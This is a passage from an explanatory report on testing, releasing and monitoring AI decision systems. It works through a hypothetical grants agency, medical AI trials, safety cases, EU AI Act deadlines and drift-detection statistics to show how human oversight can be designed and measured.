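| Test | Question it answers | What it cannot show | Result that sends the team back |
|---|---|---|---|
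| Stored cases | Does the system get past applications right? | Whether it copes with today's applications | Any group or condition misses its pass mark |
| Shadow run | Does it work on live applications? | How reviewers and applicants react to it | It approves applications whose papers it could not open, or refers far more than expected |
| Trial of people and system together | Do people decide better with it? | Rare failures, and habits that take months to form | Decisions are no better than without it, or reviewers ignore it |
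| Limited release | Does it stay within its limits when decisions count? | Failures too rare to appear in so few cases | Wrong payments reach the stopping limit, or one serious failure occurs |

In the first step, the agency tests the system on past applications that it has fully investigated and that nobody used to build or tune the system. It also runs the stress tests and adaptive attacks described earlier. These tests are cheap and harm nobody, but old applications may not include this year's forms or types of fraud.

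In a shadow run, the system processes live applications while staff decide them as before, without seeing its output. A month-long run covers 10,000 cases. The agency expects the system to refer about 18% of them, so a rate of 30% would mean something differs from the stored cases. When the system and the staff disagree, either could be wrong. If the agency treats the staff's decisions as correct, a system that corrects their mistakes will look worse than one that copies them. Somebody therefore has to investigate the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, because the system and the staff can make the same mistake.

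### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agency defines a serious failure as the system entering information from one household's papers into another household's application. The agency will accept this failure in at most 1 in 1,000 applications, or ten a month.

If the true failure rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The agency wants n to be large enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

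(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. With r = 0.001, the agency needs about 3,000 cases without a serious failure. Conversely, if n cases produce no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 3/n.

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 3,000 cases is three times better than the agency requires, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer:

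| Serious failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 65% | 97% |

The agency has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 3,000 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700, a system at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%. Testing several versions raises the chance further. If the supplier submits ten versions that are all at the limit, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Once engineers repair a fault, the earlier clean cases are evidence only about the old version.

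Testing cannot practically verify much stricter limits. The agency would need 25 years of applications to show a failure rate below one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers of safety-critical control systems typically have to assure less than one failure in a billion demands, and the agency would need 25,000 years of applications to show that. Those engineers can also rely on a nearly complete understanding of their system, which developers of a learned model lack.

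### Why 3,000 cases may be worth far fewer

The calculation assumes that each case is a fresh, independent draw from the applications the system will meet, and test cases seldom are.

Applications from the same adviser or office resemble one another, so they tend to pass or fail together. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of models also works here. If the 3,000 cases come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between failures in the same group, they are worth roughly

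3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 1,071 independent cases

The upper bound is then 2.8 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Generated test cases can raise the bound much further. If a language model writes 30 versions of each of 100 real applications, and all versions of an application pass or fail together, the agency effectively has only 100 cases, and the upper bound is 3%.

The test cases may also differ from the cases the system will handle. For example, an agency that has mostly investigated suspicious files knows little about ordinary ones. The agency also needs to measure failure rates separately for small groups. If 300 of the 3,000 cases have foreign papers and the system makes no errors on them, the agency can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is probably below 1%. It can deliberately test more of these files, as long as it weights the results when it calculates an overall rate.

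### Trials of people and system together

The third step compares reviewers who have the system with reviewers who do not. The agency could randomly choose the days when each reviewer sees recommendations. A seeded-error test can run at the same time.

Differences in decision quality also take many cases to detect. Suppose reviewers alone get 10% of referred files wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 430 files in each group. Detecting a fall to 8% takes about 3,200 in each group, or three and a half months of referred files. The agency has to investigate every file to learn the right answer. Files from the same reviewer are not independent, which raises the required numbers further.

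The largest trials of this kind have been in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and supported them in detecting cancers.

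The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
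| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper end is below 1.20, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it does not show that the AI reduced them. The range is wide because there were only about 175 interval cancers among the nearly 106,000 women in the trial.

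Choosing 20% means judging that up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women is an acceptable harm in return for less work for radiologists. The grants agency would have to make and publish the same kind of choice before testing whether software can replace a second reviewer.

The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount. However, that share also rises if screening finds more cancers that would never have caused trouble. This is less likely to explain the whole increase, because the increase appeared for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began. The analysis did not include deaths as an outcome.

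Evidence of this quality takes time to produce. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the journal article appeared in January 2026. The trial tested one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that buys a later version has to judge how much of the result applies to that version.

### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

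In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when UK general practices are given an AI stethoscope. The device records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical signals, and its software checks them for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), and valve disease. Of 205 practices, 96 received the stethoscopes and training, and 109 carried on as before. Clinicians used the device at their own discretion, as planned in the trial's protocol.

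After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in the practices with the tool was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the tool had made no detectable difference to the main outcome.

After 12 months, 70% of practices had stopped using the AI stethoscopes or were using them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped completely and that five practices made 34% of the recordings. The 972 users made 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each in a year. One of the investigators told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the stethoscope added steps to an appointment and did not connect well to the patient records.

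Such low use would hide even a large benefit. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of the practices' 700,000 patients. If those patients had been at average risk and the device had more than doubled their diagnoses, the practices' total diagnoses would have risen by only about 2%. The examined patients usually had symptoms, so their risk was higher and the same improvement would have raised the total by more.

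A second analysis compared patients whom clinicians had examined using the device with similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to get a heart-failure diagnosis. This figure received much of the publicity. *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), an announcement by the manufacturer, Eko Health, emphasised the "significant gains" among patients who had the examination.

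The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) why this comparison is much weaker evidence. Practices received the stethoscopes by lottery, but clinicians chose which patients to examine, so the comparison is no longer random. It also included only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the records of the rest. A doctor who already suspects heart failure is more likely to use the device, and matching patients on their records may not remove the resulting difference between the groups. Even when the device works, it raises false alarms. Two thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to the British Heart Foundation.

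The investigators' explanation, that the device works but clinicians did not use it, is plausible, though this trial cannot confirm it. Pillay contrasts this trial with EAGLE, a US trial in which the software's result appeared in the heart-trace report and triggered an automatic alert in the patient's record. Uptake in EAGLE was almost complete, and detection increased. The two trials tested different tools, so the contrast supports the explanation but does not prove it.

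The grants agency's main analysis should compare days when reviewers had the system, whether or not they used it, with days when they did not have it. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. The agency should name the main outcome in advance, report it first, and log how often reviewers open the system's advice. If decisions do not improve, the log can help the agency tell whether the advice was poor or reviewers did not read it.

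### Limited release with a stopping rule

The last step gives the system real authority over a few cases. The agency could start with 500 randomly chosen applications a month, then move to 2,500 and finally to all 10,000. The system would automatically approve about 400 of the first 500, and the agency would investigate each of those approvals.

If the system performs as it did in testing, it makes 1.6 wrong payments a month at this scale. The agency's limit of 80 a month for all applications corresponds to four. Suppose the rule is that the fifth wrong payment in a month ends the release and sends every application back to staff:

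| True rate of wrong payments | Chance of stopping in one month | Chance of stopping within three months |
|---|---|---|
| As in testing (1.6 a month) | 2% | 7% |
| Exactly at the limit (4 a month) | 37% | 75% |
| Twice the limit (8 a month) | 90% | 99.9% |

The rule catches a bad system quickly and rarely stops a good one. A lower threshold would catch problems earlier but cause more false alarms, which add up each month. One serious failure should also stop the release immediately, regardless of the number of wrong payments. Three months at this scale covers only 1,500 applications, so finding no serious failures would show only that their rate is below 2 in 1,000.

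The agency should write the rule down before release and give the duty manager the authority to apply it. By the third month, the agency will have announced the system and moved staff to other work, and it will be inclined to dismiss a fifth wrong payment as bad luck.

Learning from live use in this way is acceptable only if the early failures are acceptable too. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some learning by doing with new technology, but not for systems whose failures would be irreversible or otherwise have serious consequences for society. The agency can repay a household and apologise for a mistake in the first 500 cases, but a system that recommends military targets can't have a similar trial period because the harm from its mistakes could not be undone.

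### A safety case for the grants system

Someone now has to judge whether the agency's test reports, drill records and hazard analysis together show that the system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.

The top claim for the grants system might be: "For complete applications in two languages, under the current rules, the system can approve grants alone and propose refusals to reviewers without exceeding the agency's published limits on harm." Four narrower claims support it:

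| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals cause at most 80 wrong payments a month | Only applications with p below 0.02 qualify | Investigators found 8 ineligible applicants among 2,000 automatic approvals | The sample contains no flood or other emergency |
| The software alone cannot refuse anyone | Only a named reviewer can release a refusal letter | Engineers inspected the code and the access rights | A supplier's update could change the access rights |
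| Reviewers catch at least 89% of wrong refusals | They have the papers, the time and practice on known errors | They caught 96 of 100 seeded errors | The test lasted two months, and attention may fade |
| Staff can stop the system within ten minutes | Two duty officers can each act alone | The slower of two drills took eight minutes | Both drills took place in quiet hours |

In the first row, eight failures in 2,000 is a rate of 0.4%, which would mean 32 wrong payments a month. The 95% upper bound is about 0.72%, or 58 a month, which is still within the limit of 80. If investigators had found 12 ineligible applicants instead of eight, the best estimate would have been 48 a month and the upper bound about 78, just under the limit.

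The rows also differ in how much they depend on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby place assurance cases on a spectrum by how much "credit" they take for the trustworthiness of their AI components. The claim in the second row takes none, since it would hold even if the model were useless. The claim in the first row relies heavily on the model's scores, so it is the most likely to fail after a change in applicants or an update.

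The main criticism of safety cases is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to stop when they have enough. Leveson makes this objection and argues that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

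Defenders reply that without a safety case, people make the same judgement in their heads, where nobody can challenge it. They add that a case can require its authors to list doubts and answer them, which makes searching for counter-evidence part of the work. Both replies are reasonable, but people can fill a "Remaining doubt" column with harmless doubts, just as they can fill an evidence column with favourable results. The agency should therefore have someone outside the project write the doubt column, with time and money to run their own tests. Each doubt also needs someone responsible for it, a date, and a result that would require withdrawing the claim. For the fourth row, that result would be a drill in the busiest week that takes longer than ten minutes.

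### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so the requirements would cover the grants system. The high-risk list also includes credit scoring, recruitment and the handling of emergency calls. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

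Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Five of its articles bear most directly on safety by design:

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance | What the thresholds are |
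| 12, records | The system must be able to log events automatically | How much detail an investigator will need |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely | How many errors reviewers must catch |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate" and consistent level of accuracy, and resilience to faults and attacks | What level is appropriate |
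| 72, monitoring after release | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance under a written plan | Which data reveal a wrong refusal |

Article 9 roughly follows the order safety engineers prefer. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design, then control the risks that remain, then provide information and training. But the Act sets no numerical targets. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a good interface and a stop button without ever measuring whether reviewers catch errors.

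Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the agency commissioned its own system, it would be the provider and would also need evidence about any language model in the system that another company built. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of guiding questions for recruitment software and found that such a provider may not be able to get the technical information it needs to answer them, though it is still legally responsible. The agency should therefore write access to that information into the contract before it buys.

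The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed them:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include the grants system.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts.
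- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before these dates.

Other systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called this "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for releasing risky systems early. His criticism predates the final text, which keeps the exemption. A hiring tool that a private employer starts using in November 2027 may never have to comply. The grants agency has until 2030 at the latest, but waiting would be unwise because tests and logs are much cheaper to build in at the start than to add to a running system.

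### Standards and the US position

Technical standards should supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially listed, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to a recital in the European Union regulation, the late preparation of these standards was one reason for the postponement. If the standards remain late or prove inadequate, the European Commission can write common specifications to replace them. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the rules start to apply to systems like the agency's.

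One international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification shows that the organisation has suitable processes, but not that a particular system makes few mistakes, so the agency cannot accept a supplier's certificate in place of test results.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Guidance it finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to a device's AI in the application and then make them without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release.

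The FDA had not settled how to evaluate devices based on generative AI by late 2026. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". Some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). US and British regulators were still discussing suitable frameworks at a conference in October (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI guidance (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The discussion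 paper is not binding, so a hospital that wants to use a chatbot for diagnosis cannot yet rely on an agreed standard of evidence and has to set its own.

### Who should judge the evidence

EU law lets the provider of the grants system assess it internally, without an outside body, as it does for most listed uses. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the provider also carries out.

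The people who built a system know it best and can assess it cheaply, but they also want to release it. AI companies already let some outsiders test models before release. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such testing is largely voluntary, so the company decides how much access the testers get, and a poor result does not by itself stop a release.

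The EU's AI Act requires outside assessors for some biometric systems. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, these assessors can examine the training and test data where they need to, run their own tests if the provider's are not good enough, and refuse to certify the system. If nothing else settles whether the system complies, they can ask for access to the model. But providers can usually choose their assessor, so one known to be strict may lose work.

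The grants agency can get a more independent assessment because it has fewer secrets and a public body oversees it. The national audit office could appoint the assessor, pay a fee that does not depend on the result, and keep a set of investigated applications that neither the agency nor the supplier has seen. The assessor would write the doubts in the safety case and publish the report. The agency could ask to remove details that would help fraudsters, such as which documents the software checks least well, but the audit office would decide each request.

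The head of the agency should still sign the release, since an assessor cannot be accountable to a household that the system wrongly refuses. If the head releases the system against the assessor's advice, the reasons should appear in the same published report.

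## Monitoring the system in use

When the head of the agency signs the release, the evidence covers one version of the system and applications from one period. Afterwards the applicants change, the ministry rewrites its rules and the supplier ships updates. Monitoring has to show whether the system still makes as few errors as it did in testing, using only what the software recorded when it handled each application.

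### What to record for each decision

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| The application as it arrived, with the source and date of each document | Running the same case again |
| The versions of the model, its instructions, the eligibility rules and the thresholds | Listing every decision that a faulty update touched |
| The score p, and any file the software failed to open | Checking calibration, and finding decisions based on half a file |
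| The recommendation and the facts behind it | Explaining a refusal to the household or a tribunal |
| What the reviewer saw, opened and decided, with times | Telling a real check from a click |
| The payment or letter that followed | Noticing when a later step in the software undid an override |
| The outcome of any audit, appeal or repeat application, and the chance that an audit would pick this case | Estimating error rates for all applicants |

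The selection chance in the last row is easy to forget. If auditors investigate a random 200 of the month's 8,000 automatic approvals, each one stands for 40, so two errors suggest 80 wrong payments. If they also add files that looked suspicious without recording which ones, multiplying by 40 gives a meaningless number.

The most useful monitoring records depend on the system's role in the decision. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a system that runs silently produces outputs that can be compared with outcomes. When staff make the decision, their edits and overrides are also evidence. When the system acts first, the evidence includes its actions, the cases it escalated and what staff found on later review.

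EU law divides monitoring between the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, traced these duties for software that clears some prostate scans without a radiologist. Under the AI Act, the provider and the hospital must each keep the logs they control, and the hospital must also monitor the system in operation and report risks. They found that medical-device law requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Outside medicine, a slow rise in wrong refusals might therefore never be reported to a regulator if no single refusal counts as a serious incident.

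Logs also contain the private documents of people in trouble. The agency can delete these documents once audits and appeals are over and keep only the extracted fields, but then nobody can rerun the old cases.

### Input drift

The agency's easiest early check is to run 200 old applications through the system every night. These inputs never change, so if more answers differ than usual, somebody has probably altered the model, its instructions or the software around it. The test can detect a supplier's unannounced update within a day, but it gives no information about new applicants.

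For new applicants, the agency compares today's applications with a reference period. The population stability index (PSI), a measure that banks use widely, sorts cases into groups and adds up the changes in their shares:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 80% of applications normally include all the required documents, 15% lack one and 5% lack several. After a flood, the shares change to 60%, 25% and 15%, giving a population stability index (PSI) of 0.058 + 0.051 + 0.110 = 0.22. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this threshold as a heuristic with no known error rate.

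A two-sample test asks instead whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes D, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the old and new values. With n new and m old cases, it raises an alarm at the 5% level when

D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The test flags a difference between a day's 500 applications and 10,000 old ones only if the gap exceeds 6.2 percentage points. Between two full months of applications, a gap of 1.9 points is enough, so with large samples the test flags differences too small to matter.

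PSI has the opposite problem with small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on income records in which nothing had changed. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm every day. With 100 it raised one on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none. The agency's 500 applications a day are therefore probably enough for PSI, but staff at a district office with 50 a day would learn to ignore its alarms.

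In the same simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days. An agency shouldn't count on that, because 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days. Dividing the 5% by the number of inputs fixes this, but the tests then miss more small changes. Some detectors already missed many changes. When Singh shifted people's ages by as much as 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised the alarm on up to 90% of days, while a method that trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones did so on at most 46%.

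Even a real change in inputs often does not make the decisions worse. If twice as many self-employed people apply and the system judges them as accurately as everyone else, the PSI rises but no household is worse off. It is more dangerous when the decisions become wrong and the inputs do not change. After a change in the rules, for example, the system can refuse people who now qualify while every measure of input drift stays flat.

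Solozobov tested a combination of indirect signals in a simulation with about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. The combination detected every change in the mix of transactions. It never detected a change in the pattern of fraud when the transactions looked the same, and no measure of the inputs alone could have done so. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to audit 50 extra applications from the group that changed, but not to pause anything.

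### Scores, referrals and overrides

The system's own outputs are available on the same day. It normally refers 18% of the day's 500 applications, and if only chance were at work, the rate r would almost always stay within

r ± 3 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This gives a range of 12.8% to 23.2%, or 64 to 116 files. Actual days vary more because Mondays differ from Fridays, so the agency should compare each day with the same weekday. PSI would be a poor substitute here. If automatic approvals fell from 80% to 70%, referrals rose from 18% to 27% and proposed refusals rose from 2% to 3%, the reviewers' workload would increase by half, but PSI would be only 0.05. But monitoring referral rates doesn't detect errors that cancel out, such as when the system wrongly approves one group and wrongly refers another.

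Adding up p over all automatic approvals gives another quick estimate, the expected number of wrong payments, which is normally 32 a month. The sum is accurate only if p is well calibrated. After a change in the rules, the true number could triple while the sum stays at 32. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically make the model look better than it is just when someone needs an accurate estimate.

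The override rate takes a few days longer. A rise is informative. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, participants rejected more of the advice as it got worse, though few of them mentioned a fault. A flat rate tells the agency much less, as two invented months show:

| Among 1,800 referred files | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 180 | 360 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 126 (70%) | 126 (35%) |
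| Correct recommendations that reviewers reverse | 54 | 54 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 54 | 234 |

The number of overrides can stay the same if the system makes twice as many errors but reviewers catch only half as large a share of them. Review times and records of which documents were opened may show that reviewers have become less attentive. For example, a reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on a file and now spends five is working differently. Only seeded errors or audits measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

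### Outcomes that never arrive

Complaints and outcome data arrive last, often by months. Solozobov estimates that confirming a suspected problem in a risk model can take six months or more when outcomes and approval of new software are both slow. Complaint counts are also too small to detect a rise in errors reliably. If one in 20 wrongly refused households complains, a doubling of wrong refusals from 20 to 40 a month raises the number of complaints from one to two.

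Wrongly refused households seldom appear in the records, so a model trained on those records learns to repeat the refusals. The agency can check its refusals more easily than a bank can, because an investigator can still establish whether a refused household was eligible. With about 770 refusals a month, suppose auditors investigate 100 at random and find five wrong. The best estimate is 39 wrong refusals a month, but the 95% range is about 13 to 87, which includes the agency's own limit of 50. The agency needs several months of such audits to tell whether it is within that limit. A second review of every refusal supplies outcomes faster, but a second reviewer with the same papers can repeat the first one's mistake. Tracking refused households that reapply and succeed costs almost nothing and finds some errors, but only among those who reapply.

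No investigation can show whether a refused borrower would have repaid. To find out, a bank has to lend to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse, preferably small sums to applicants who just missed the threshold. Even this can leave someone with a debt they can't pay. The grants agency doesn't need to pay people at random, because it can find out by investigating.

The agency should never refuse likely eligible people at random to improve its statistics, just as a hospital should not withhold an alert it knows to be useful. Random audits also burden households. Demanding bank statements from a family living in a sports hall makes their situation harder, so the agency should pay first, audit afterwards, and explain that it chose the file at random. When an audit finds a wrong refusal, the household gets its money at once.

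Acting on an alert distorts the records in a different way. Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and early treatment saves 20 of them. The records then show only 20 deteriorations, so the alert appears half as accurate as it was. Retraining the model on those records would teach it that such patients are fairly safe, which would remove the alerts that protected them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which such feedback made successful models appear to get worse. In that work, monitoring that accounted for the feedback avoided harmful retraining. The grants office has a milder version of the problem when an applicant with p = 0.4 sends the missing payslip on request and proves eligible, because the case then looks like a false alarm.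 Recording the request as well as the outcome prevents this confusion.

### Designing the audit

The agency's limit of 80 wrong payments a month amounts to 1% of its 8,000 automatic approvals. Suppose it accepts that rate as normal and wants an alarm if the rate rises to 3%, or 240 wrong payments. It audits a random sample each month and sounds the alarm at a fixed number of errors:

| Audits a month | Alarm at | False alarm in a month, at 1% | Catches a rise to 3% in one month | In two months |
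|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 errors | About 2% | About 55% | 80% |
| 200 | 4 errors | About 14% | About 85% | 98% |
| 500 | 11 errors | About 1% | About 88% | 99% |

With 200 audits a month and an alarm set at six wrong payments, the agency has only slightly more than a 50% chance of noticing in the first month that wrong payments have tripled. If each audit costs 100 euros, increasing the number to 500 adds 30,000 euros a month. The agency would then detect the rise about two thirds of a month sooner on average, which saves roughly 107,000 euros each time, so the extra audits pay for themselves only if such rises happen more than three times a year.

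Lowering the alarm threshold to four errors brings nearly the same benefit without any extra audits. The 14% false-alarm rate applies only to a system already running at its limit, where a closer look is worthwhile anyway. At the 0.4% error rate the agency found in testing, four errors would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of months. The agency should therefore start with the lower threshold and run 500 audits when it has a specific reason, such as a flood or a new version.

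Auditors who investigate ten approvals each working day can keep a running count over the last 200 instead of waiting for the end of the month. Checking the count daily produces more false alarms than checking it monthly, so the agency should simulate the rule before adopting it.

An overall sample can easily miss problems in small groups. Suppose a tenth of approvals go to people with foreign papers, and their error rate jumps from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 1.9%, and the six-error alarm goes off in about 18% of months. The agency should therefore draw a separate sample for each group it worries about. An audit of this size also cannot reliably detect serious failures that occur once in 1,000 cases, since 200 audited cases have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

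### From an alarm to a new version

Monitoring often stops at the alarm. The US standards body NIST held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote a participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The agency can write its plan on half a page:

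| Alarm | Who hears of it | What changes at once | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | The monitoring analyst, next working day | 50 extra audits in the group that changed | Those audits show a normal error rate |
| More of the nightly 200 answers differ than usual | The analyst and the supplier, same morning | The previous version takes over | The supplier explains the change and the new version passes its tests |
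| Referrals outside the normal range | The duty manager, same day | Reviewers take the affected class unless the cause is known and harmless | Someone finds and fixes the cause |
| Four errors in 200 audits | The duty manager and the head of grants, same day | Reviewers take the kind of approval where the errors cluster | New audits of that kind are clean |

The pause has to be narrow, because sending every automatic approval to reviewers would add 400 files a day to the 90 they already handle. They would soon be confirming approvals without reading the files.

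Reducing a system's authority is often better than switching it off. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose recording the conditions under which a system may take each action, and having staff withhold, downgrade or suspend the action when those conditions are not met. In the grants office, approvals for flooded districts could drop from "acts unless vetoed" to "acts after approval" until audits look normal again. Liu and Liu do not present their examples as evidence that the scheme makes delegated action safe.

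People at different levels have to respond to problems, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't see a trend. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches aggregate results and can recalibrate or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer could order retraining based on, for example, patients' reports. The grants agency has to name a person for each of these levels, because an analyst who sees drift can't correct it without the authority to order a repair.

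Retraining should rarely be the first response. A broken link to the benefits register or an outdated rules file can trigger the same alarms as a change among applicants, and retraining would adapt the model to the fault without fixing it. In the studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, remedies included new rules for routing images, recalibration, troubleshooting and replacing the model outright. The agency should retrain when audits have confirmed the errors, the cause is a change in the cases or the rules, and it has enough investigated applications of the new kind to train on.

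The new version then goes through the same tests as the first one and runs in shadow beside the old one. The cases where the two versions disagree are the most informative. Suppose they disagree on whether to approve 200 of a month's 10,000 applications, and investigators find the new one right on 130 and the old one right on 70. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance, and the agency can expect 60 fewer errors a month with the new one. It should still read the 70 cases the new version got wrong before switching. If most of them involve households with foreign papers, the new version makes fewer errors overall but more for those households.

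After the switch, the agency sets new reference values for scores, referrals and overrides, audits 500 approvals in the first month, and keeps the old version ready to take over.

### How many organisations monitor, and what they find

The best figures come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a national survey in which 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents didn't know. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that do any monitoring, apparently from the same survey, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* repeats that claim. The breakdown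 in the federal report shows that the correct figure for any monitoring is 79%.

Both numbers are self-reports from the half of hospitals that answered, and a hospital could count one look at a spreadsheet. They also predate a large rise in the use of generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it by 2025, more than double the share a year earlier.

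In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) cites a much bleaker figure from a review of clinical deployments. None of the 12 studies reviewed reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil goes too far in concluding that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", because a study may end at launch or leave such arrangements out, and clinician oversight is only one kind of monitoring. El Arab and colleagues found working examples, including one in which consultants gave second reads and staff tracked patients who came back.

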